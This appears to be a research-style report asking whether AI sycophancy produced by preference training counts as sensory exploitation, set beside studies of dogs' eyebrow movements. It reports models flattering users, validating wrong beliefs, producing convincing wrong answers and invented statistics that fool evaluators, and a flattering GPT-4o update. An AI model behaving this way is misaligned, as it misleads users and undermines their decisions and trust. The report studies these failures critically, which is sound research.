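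Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied how people react to advice about their own behaviour. In one experiment, 804 people imagined being the person in a dispute whom most human readers had judged to be in the wrong. They then read an AI answer that either endorsed their actions or agreed with those readers. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not.

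In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The sycophantic answers made them surer that they were in the right, by 2.04 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and 1.04 in the second. Their willingness to repair the relationship fell by 1.45 and 0.49 points.

Each person saw only one kind of answer, so we cannot infer from the 9% how often people would choose flattery in a direct comparison. But many users give feedback in a similar way, by rating a single answer about something that matters to them.

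### What reward models score highly

A reward model trained on people's choices might learn something other than what their judgements suggest. To investigate this, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which users stated one of 266 common misconceptions, then scored possible answers with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. An answer that agreed with the misconception scored higher than a brief correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than agreement, but for the hardest misconceptions, agreement scored higher 45% of the time.

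The sycophantic answers had an unfair advantage because each was the one another reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. Explanation also made a large difference, so some of what looks like a reward for agreement in the first comparison may have been a reward for saying more than a bare correction.

Human judges tended to prefer the explained corrections to the sycophantic answers, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. The answers were addressed to imaginary users who held the false beliefs, not to the judges, and the judges could not look anything up. People can therefore reward a sycophantic answer because it convinces them, without wanting to please or be pleased.

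Shapira and colleagues tested several publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had a higher average reward than the corrections on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each question and used these scores to keep the one with the highest reward. This method, called best-of-N sampling, imitates preference training without changing the model, and selection becomes stronger as N, the number of answers, increases. As N increased, sycophancy rose on questions where the average reward was higher for agreement and fell on the others. The model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

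The results for sycophancy in Claude 2 were also mixed. Sharma and colleagues found that when they selected the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers were less likely to adopt a wrong answer the user suggested or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat mistakes about poets and to praise work that the user liked.

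Claude 2 was already sycophantic when preference training began, so it must have picked up some of the tendency from the original training text or the example answers. Preference training did not remove the sycophancy, though it should have if the reward model had penalised it strongly.

### Answers that convince people but are wrong

A model can win approval in ways other than agreeing with people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* whether training also makes wrong answers more convincing. They distinguished what developers want, what a hurried person approves, and what a reward model predicts that person will approve. Training optimizes for the reward model's prediction, so a language model can score higher without becoming more correct.

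In one study, researchers trained one model to answer questions about long passages, using two reward models, and another to write short programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. After training, approval rose by 9.4 or 6.0 percentage points for answers, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 for programs, but correctness barely changed. With one of the reward models, people accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0% before training. For wrong programs, the figure rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Some answers cited invented statistics, and some faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

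These results need serious qualification because the code cut the passages very short, as Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In about 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text contained too little information to answer the question, so the language model usually could not work out the right answer. The reward model received none of the passage and could judge only how plausible an argument sounded. The original paper's first author told Chandna, Fluri and Carroll that human judges in an earlier study had not had the whole passage either, but those judges had other ways to check the answers.

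Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the passage experiments with the full text, a newer language model and instructions to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut text from the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but it may not explain all of the original result.

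They did not repeat the human evaluation of the answers. The original judgements are still good evidence that selection can produce convincing errors when the reward model cannot distinguish true answers from false ones, but weak evidence that ordinary preference training does so, because developers normally give both models the necessary information.

### The GPT-4o update

Developers can also use reactions from ordinary users as a reward. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

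The company blamed a combination of changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said the changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal favours plain answers by 0.5, while user ratings favour flattering answers by 0.405. Plain answers are ahead by 0.095, and training with β = 0.1 reduces flattery from 10% of answers to about 4%. If the developers lower the weight of the main signal so that it favours plain answers by only 0.3, flattering answers are ahead by 0.105, and the same training raises flattery from 10% to about 24%, even if nobody decided to reward flattery overall.

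Before releasing the update, OpenAI gave it to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test specifically for sycophancy at that stage and released the update because of the users' response.

OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no measurements. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so we cannot tell how much the ratings alone contributed. The case is still valuable evidence because it concerns a commercial product rather than an experiment designed to look for the problem.

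### Selecting replies that change minds

In preference training, people say which answers they like. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, instead selected replies by their predicted effect on people's beliefs. Across three studies, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom gave their opinions on political issues before and after experiments in which most of them talked with a language model instructed to persuade them.

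The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to train a reward model to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. In later conversations, the language model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the person saw the one that the reward model scored highest.

In models the researchers had trained only for general conversation, this selection increased persuasion by 2.32 points on a 100-point scale. A small model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. The selected replies also contained about 1.15 more factual claims per conversation, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 percentage points.

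Replies with many claims were more persuasive, but false claims do not seem to have added to the effect. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it became less accurate but not significantly more persuasive. Accuracy may have suffered because the selection did not favour it.

Selection had a much smaller effect on leading commercial models, averaging 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model would have less variation to select from. They also trained models to copy about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. This did not make the models significantly more persuasive, but it increased the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points.

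### Length, confidence and warmth

People may also favour answers that are long or sound confident. Wen and colleagues cite studies from 2023 in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive or wordy. In another 2023 study, researchers trained a model on a reward learned from users' votes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and the model's answers became longer and worse.

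Length is difficult to study on its own because a longer answer often explains more. The reward model that scored brief corrections poorly gave much better scores to corrections with an explanation, and users might well prefer those too. To show a bias towards length, researchers would need to compare answers that differ in length but are equally informative.

Lujain Ibrahim and two colleagues showed in a 2026 *Nature* study, cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A developer who wanted only a friendlier model might therefore get one that corrects people less often.

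### Sycophancy without human judges

An AI judge can reward agreement too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write scoring rules for 20 desirable values, such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a small model with these rules and another with rules that favoured the opposite.

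For all 20 values, the first model agreed inappropriately more often than its counterpart. The averages were 39.9% and 36.9%, compared with 37.9% for a model trained with a neutral judge. The gap grew from 0.34 points after 10 steps of training to 2.95 points after 1,000. The effect is small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. Twenty values chosen at random had effects in both directions.

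Information about the user can increase sycophancy without further training. Researchers placed a paragraph describing an invented user just before a message written for that person. Across 14 models, this increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points, ranging from 0.3 in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Paragraphs describing somebody else made little difference.

Without any such paragraph, the models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. At least on this test, a company can produce a model that almost never agrees when it shouldn't, but the comparison doesn't show which part of the training is responsible.

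### Changing what the judge rewards

Shapira and colleagues worked out that the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing sycophancy is a deduction for agreeing with a user who is wrong. In their worked example, a deduction of 0.405 would cancel the judges' preference, and the model would continue to flatter 10% of the time. Developers would need a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when an answer only implies it. A model might also learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. The researchers did not train a model with this deduction, but they cite a 2024 study in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

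Sharma and colleagues estimated how much a better judge could reduce sycophancy. They instructed a language model to be sycophantic and had it write 4,096 answers to each misconception. For the hardest misconceptions, the answer that Claude 2's reward model scored highest was sycophantic about 75% of the time. A judge that always chose a truthful answer if there was one would have picked a sycophantic answer from the same set about 25% of the time.

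## Whether AI outputs tuned to human biases count as sensory exploitation

A language model that flatters because flattery earned high scores has something in common with a male cockroach whose secretion tastes of sugar. In both cases, the receivers' response made a trait more common. Basolo wrote her criteria for animals with family trees, but they translate into four questions about an AI output:

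1. Did people have the bias before the output appeared?
2. Did the model's outputs vary, so that there was something to select?
3. Did this kind of output become more common because of how people responded to it?
4. Does the bias, measured separately, predict the form of the output?

None of the works discussed here addresses whether AI outputs are sensory exploitation. Some researchers apply ideas about animal signals to AI, but the argument in this section is the report's own. The answers in the table rely mostly on the experiments in the previous section.

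| Kind of output | Did the bias come first? | Did outputs vary? | Did people's responses make it more common? | Does the bias predict its form? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Almost certainly | Yes | In some cases | Fairly well |
| Length | Probably | Yes | Probably, in one study | Unclear, as long answers often explain more |
| Confident tone | Probably | Yes | Not clearly shown | Plausible but untested |
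| Human-like warmth | Almost certainly | Yes | Not clearly shown | Yes, but so does human text |
| Persuasion-trained text | Unclear which bias it fits | Yes, though less in leading models | Within a conversation, but hardly beyond it | Unclear |

These biases are much easier to date than those of fish and frogs, because people liked being agreed with long before anyone built a language model. Developers can also save a copy of a model at each stage of training, so researchers can examine its "ancestor" directly. But people may acquire some tastes by using chatbots. For example, someone who likes tidy lists only because the useful answers they have read were formatted that way developed the taste after seeing the lists.

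The case for sensory exploitation is strongest for flattery. People choose agreeable answers slightly more often, some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's training, and OpenAI partly blamed user ratings for the flattering GPT-4o update. The main evidence on warmth comes from models that researchers deliberately trained to be warm, so it doesn't show that training on ratings would also make models warmer.

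In the persuasion experiments, selecting among replies did not change the language model that produced them. This is like a female choosing the best of a male's songs when her choice does not affect what his sons inherit. Training models to copy persuasive conversations could have made the results of selection last, but it had no significant effect on persuasion.

During training, the immediate receiver is usually a reward model rather than a person. If the reward model has picked up a bias that people lack, the language model may fit that bias, much as Laan and de Polavieja's patterned birds fitted the errors of a network. Such outputs would exploit the reward model, but researchers would have to measure the bias in people to show that the outputs exploit them too.

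### Dogs that raise their eyebrows

Domestic animals are the closest biological precedent, because people have long decided which of them to feed, keep and breed. Dogs can raise their inner eyebrows, which makes their eyes look larger and their faces more like a puppy's. Adults tend to find human infants with large eyes cuter and feel more inclined to look after them. If people favoured dogs that made this movement, the human response to babies could have shaped dogs' faces.

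Waller, Peirce and colleagues (2013), in *Paedomorphic Facial Expressions Give Dogs a Selective Advantage*, filmed bull breeds at four British shelters while an experimenter stood in front of each dog's kennel for two minutes. They then counted the dog's facial movements and recorded how many days it waited for a home. Among the 27 dogs they analysed, those that raised their brows more often were adopted sooner (a correlation of −0.50). The fitted curve predicted a wait of about 50 days for a dog that raised its brows five times, 35 days for ten times and 28 days for fifteen.

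The result is suggestive at best. Waller and colleagues tested twelve correlations, and none would be significant after the usual correction for testing so many. They also left out two dogs with unusually long stays of 82 and 87 days. Dogs that wagged their tails more waited longer for a home, which the researchers interpret as evidence that people's preference for young-looking faces outweighs even signs of a friendly temperament. But they didn't measure how well the dogs turned out as pets.

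The movement also fits more than one human bias. People make a similar movement when they are sad, so adopters may have felt sorry for the dogs. The movement also exposes more of the white of the eye, which people may find attractive. Any of the three biases could make people like the movement, so we can't tell from the adoption times which one mattered.

Kaminski, Waller and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution of facial muscle anatomy in dogs*, compared dogs with grey wolves to look for signs of past selection. They dissected six dogs and four wolves and found that the muscle that raises the inner brow was normally distinct in dogs, while wolves usually had only a few fibres or a tendon in its place. The abstract calls the muscle "uniformly present" in dogs, although according to a table note, the researchers could not find it in the Siberian husky. They also filmed 27 shelter dogs and nine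 captive wolves for about two minutes each. The dogs raised their brows a median of ten times and the wolves twice, and only dogs made the most intense movements. The researchers proposed that human preference had selected for expressive eyebrows during domestication.

Comparing only dogs and wolves can't show whether dogs gained the muscle or wolves lost it. Cunningham, Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Coyotes can do 'puppy dog eyes' too*, found the muscle well developed in all ten coyotes they dissected. Genetic tests on four of the coyotes showed no significant dog ancestry, so interbreeding with dogs is an unlikely explanation. African wild dogs have the muscle too, and Sexton, Diogo and colleagues (2024), in *Raising an Eye at Facial Muscle Morphology in Canids*, also concluded that such muscles are not unique to dogs.

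The newest evidence comes from South America. In *Beyond Domestication*, de Souza-Junior, Souza and colleagues (2026) dissected 12 animals from four wild species and found the muscle in all of them. The ancestors of those species separated from those of wolves and dogs about nine or ten million years ago, long before domestication began roughly 33,000 years ago. Most likely, an early ancestor of all these animals had the muscle and grey wolves largely lost it.

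Human preference could still have changed how dogs use it. De Souza-Junior and colleagues cite one study that found more fast-twitch fibres, which suit quick movements, in dogs' facial muscles than in wolves', and another in which dogs held the raised brow longer than wolves did when greeting people. However, people in the second study behaved more warmly towards the dogs, which might explain part of the difference.

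Researchers also dispute whether dogs raise their brows to communicate. *Human attention affects facial expressions in domestic dogs* reports that dogs raised them more when a person was facing them than when the person's back was turned. Bremhorst, Mills and colleagues (2021), in *‘Puppy Dog Eyes’ Are Associated With Eye Movements, Not Communication*, trained 21 pet dogs to wait for a reward from either a machine or a visible person. The dogs raised their brows more when no person was there, and only 6% of the brow raises occurred without an eye movement. All the dogs did the test with the machine first, so the order may have contributed to the difference. But if dogs mostly raise their brows when they move their eyes, they may do it more in front of an attentive person because they are looking around more.

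People could have made a brow movement more common by favouring dogs that made it, even if the movement only accompanies looking. If their preference had no such effect, the movement is a cue that people respond to, not a signal. The dog studies make a human bias plausible but haven't shown that it changed dogs. The evidence for language models is better in one respect, because researchers can train a model and see what changes.

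### Mimicry without a bias

The closest published argument about AI concerns mimicry. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, ask whether human-like behaviour is evidence that an AI system is conscious. They define mimicry as a relation between an original, a mimic and a receiver. The original has an observable feature that normally indicates something else about it. The mimic has a similar feature, and the receiver's response to the resemblance explains why.

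In one of their examples, a monarch butterfly's wing pattern indicates that it is toxic, and the viceroy has a similar pattern because predators avoid butterflies that look like monarchs. In another, a toy plays the word "hello" when a child switches it on. A person's "hello" normally indicates an intention to greet. The toy has no such intention, and it makes the sound because children recognise the greeting.

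Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that language models have the same structure. The first stage of training rewards a model only for matching human text, so different text would lead to different answers even if the world were the same. When a person writes that Sacramento is the capital of California, we can normally infer that the writer knows it. When a model writes the same sentence, the best explanation is that the sentence resembles human ones and was produced for users who will read it as meaningful. They conclude that we can't infer from such text alone that a model is conscious, which leaves open whether it is.

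This nearly describes a sensory trap, and the description fits human-like warmth better than other outputs. When a person says "I'm so sorry to hear that," it usually indicates sympathy, and people may respond to the same words from a chatbot in some of the same ways. A preference for long answers, by contrast, need not depend on the answers resembling something else.

Mimicry in Schwitzgebel and Pober's sense also differs from exploitation. A sensory trap works because the receiver's response to the original carries over to the mimic, whereas the response to a mimic in their sense can be quite different, as when an audience laughs at a clown who copies a depressed person's walk. During the first stage of training, no reader's reaction makes a sentence more or less likely, so the third of the four questions has no clear "yes" until preference training begins. Schwitzgebel and Pober note that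 later training can strengthen mimicry by rewarding human-like answers or weaken it by rewarding correct ones.

A mimic may even acquire the quality it imitates. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's blog post *How the Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness Works* (2024), the philosopher Eddy Nahmias pointed out that a butterfly that evolved to copy a monarch's poison, rather than its appearance, would be poisonous. Similarly, if people reward answers that seem knowledgeable and can check them well, the easiest way for a model to seem knowledgeable may be to become knowledgeable. People's response to signs of knowledge would then be reliable, as a female lamprey's response to a mature male's odour seems to be.

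### Is this just breeding or design?

Developers can choose a goal for preference training without choosing the traits that achieve it, even though their control over the reward may make the process seem closer to breeding or engineering than to evolution. If a developer rewards answers that users rate highly and the model starts to flatter, the users' ratings explain the flattery, which the developer may neither want nor expect. Kaminski and colleagues suppose that people favoured dogs with expressive eyebrows "consciously or unconsciously", and an owner can keep the sweetest-looking puppy without intending to select for its facial muscles.

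This reply fails when developers want the trait itself. Suppose a company believes that lonely customers stay longer with an affectionate chatbot, and trains one on affectionate conversations that its staff wrote. The company used its knowledge of the bias to design the affection, as an advertiser does with a slogan, even though users might respond exactly as they would if ratings had produced the affection.

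Schwitzgebel's blog post counts a feature as mimicry if it is "selected or designed" for its effect on a receiver. Grouping selection with design makes sense for his question, which is what a receiver can infer from the feature. But sensory exploitation is a claim about how a trait became common, so here selection and design need to be separated. Both can also affect the same trait at different times. For example, selection through ratings might first produce flattery, and the company might then notice it and decide to keep it to increase use.

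### Habits copied from human text

People flattered each other, sounded surer than they were and wrote warm letters long before models learned from their text. A model may therefore flatter because it copied people, rather than because it was rewarded for flattery. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its preference training, so this objection is at least partly right.

A habit that a model copied from its training text may still involve sensory exploitation if preference training strengthens it. Human preference apparently didn't create the muscle that raises a dog's brow, but it could have made the movement more frequent or more intense. Ryan's original account of sensory exploitation also emphasised changes to existing traits. Preference training can likewise explain only the increase in a habit. If a model flattered in 10% of its answers before preference training and 12% afterwards,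 copying would explain most of its flattery. If the figure rose to 60%, preference training would explain most of it.

Selection may also have shaped the habits in human text before any model was trained on it. A salesperson who notices that a compliment works will use it again, and others will copy it. Some of those compliments end up in writing, and a model trained on that writing starts with phrases that already fit a human bias.

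### A sender with no offspring

Unlike a male frog, whose call can help him leave descendants, a language model has none, so it is unclear who benefits when it flatters someone. The beneficiary could be the model, the company or the user who enjoys the compliment.

Some definitions of AI deception include a benefit to the deceiver. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey that cites work on animal signals, defines deception by an output's effects rather than the system's intentions. Under its definition, an output is deceptive if it leads the receiver to form false beliefs and act in ways that benefit the system. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) uses a definition from research on animal behaviour because researchers haven't settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models. It defines deception as misrepresenting the truth in a way that can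 affect the receiver's behaviour, "typically to the deceiver's benefit."

Sensory exploitation requires a trait that spreads because receivers respond to it. It does not require a false belief, or any benefit beyond the trait becoming more common. Praise for a good essay can be accurate and still appear in the answer because readers like praise. In preference training, the trait that spreads is the model's tendency to produce such praise.

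Human preferences can also shape objects that have no interests and so cannot benefit from the change. Waller and colleagues cite studies in which people preferred teddy bears with large eyes. If manufacturers copy the bears that sell best, later bears may have larger eyes.

The lack of offspring raises a different difficulty, because the biological definition requires a signal to evolve. An algorithm that adjusts a single model is in some ways more like an animal learning from rewards. A dog that gets a biscuit whenever it tilts its head may tilt its head more often, but nothing has evolved. The comparison with evolution is closer when developers try out several versions of a model on users, release the one people like best and build the next from it. On the strict definition, AI outputs still do not count as sensory exploitation. They could count if we extended the biologists' term to other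 processes that select and retain variants, which seems reasonable if we say we are doing so, because the explanation has the same structure.

### Are people simply choosing what they value?

A receiver bias need not be a mistake. Cockroaches' taste for sugar, for example, is useful to them. So a preference for polite answers over rude ones could be a receiver bias even if the person simply likes politeness.

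However, this reply creates a worse problem, because it makes the term cover nearly every successful result of preference training. People already valued almost everything they value in an answer before AI existed. They preferred correct train times to wrong ones, for example, so a chatbot that learns from ratings to give correct train times would be "exploiting a pre-existing bias." We would then learn very little about any of these results by applying the term to them.

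Biologists check whether a mating preference existed before the male trait it favors because preferences can also evolve in response to male traits. Human preferences have had no time to evolve in response to chatbots, so this test rules out little here. We need another way to distinguish exploitation from ordinary usefulness.

One way to identify exploitation is to compare people's immediate choices with what they would choose given enough time and information. If they prefer long answers because those answers explain more, they should still prefer them after checking, which would be equivalent to the direct benefits account of mate choice. If they prefer an answer padded with repetition only until they notice the padding, length is attracting them for some other reason. An output that matches people's immediate choice but conflicts with their informed one is a much clearer case of exploitation.

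Requiring a mistake makes the term narrower for AI than for animals, because many biological cases, such as the fiddler crab's sand hood, don't involve one. But without that requirement, the same evidence would fit exploitation and good service equally well.

### A test that could decide a case

An experiment on a single feature, such as agreeing with a user's factual mistake, could work like this:

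1. Researchers write pairs of answers that differ only in that feature and ask people to choose quickly between them.
2. Similar people judge the same pairs with plenty of time and reliable sources. The difference between the two groups is the measure of bias.
3. Before training anything, the researchers write down how they expect the outputs to change.
4. They train some copies of a model on quick choices, some on considered choices and some on random ones, and vary the strength of training in each group.
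5. Judges who don't know how each copy was trained check its answers to new questions.

The choices used for training should come from different people and different questions than those used to measure the bias. Otherwise, the measured bias would only describe the training data, which is the circularity Basolo wanted to avoid. The copies trained on random choices show whether training itself changes the feature, regardless of what people prefer.

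Suppose people choose the answer that agrees with a mistake 60% of the time when they are quick and 30% of the time when they can check. The model initially agrees with 10% of mistakes. With the formula from the previous section, in which a smaller β means stronger training, the two sets of choices should lead to these rates of agreement:

| β | After training on quick choices | After training on considered choices |
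|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 46% | 0.2% |

Real results would be less neat, but the pattern to look for is a gap in agreement between the two sets of choices that widens as training gets stronger. If agreement rose about equally with both sets, people would seem to value it even on reflection. If it also rose with random choices, something else about the training would be responsible. If agreement hardly changed in any group, the model probably learned the habit from its original text or examples.

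Giving judges more time, like feeding Proctor's water mites, changes the receiver's state without changing the signal. Researchers could also train separate models on choices from groups of people with stronger and weaker biases, and see whether the stronger biases lead to outputs more strongly tuned to them.

Parts of this experiment have been done. Shapira and colleagues varied the strength of selection using reward models, and Sharma and colleagues compared a reward model's choices with those of a judge that always preferred the truth. None of the studies described here did all three steps: measuring the bias separately in people, varying the training, and comparing the results with considered judgement.

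The test works best for facts, because people can look them up. It is harder to use for warmth. A grieving person might want comfort more than information and still want it after a week's thought, in which case a comforting answer would be consistent with their considered judgement. People can also disagree after careful thought, or remain biased however long they think. The experiment could show that a model's outputs differ from what people endorse after reflection, but not that their considered judgements are correct.

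### Exploiting, harming and wronging

Even a clear result would explain only why an output became common, not whether it harms anyone. An output that spread because it fits a bias might help a frightened patient, who reads medical advice to the end because its tone is kind. Another might lead someone to lose a friend by telling them they were right in a quarrel. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic answers made people less willing to repair a relationship. This is some evidence of harm, though the researchers measured intentions rather than what happened to the relationships.

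A wrong is different again, because it requires someone who can be responsible for how they treat another person. A water mite can't be responsible in this way, so it doesn't wrong a female by trembling. But a company can wrong its users if it learns that its chatbot flatters them into bad decisions and keeps the flattery because it sells. If the company had tested carefully for sycophancy and missed a rare form of it, users might suffer the same harm without being wronged.

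People can also be wronged without being worse off. Suppose a campaign secretly uses a chatbot tuned to wear down people's resistance, and persuades them to have a vaccination that benefits them. They could still object to how the campaign treated them. Whether that objection is justified depends on what the campaign knew, what it told people and whether they could refuse, not on whether the chatbot's phrases came from ratings, human text or a copywriter.
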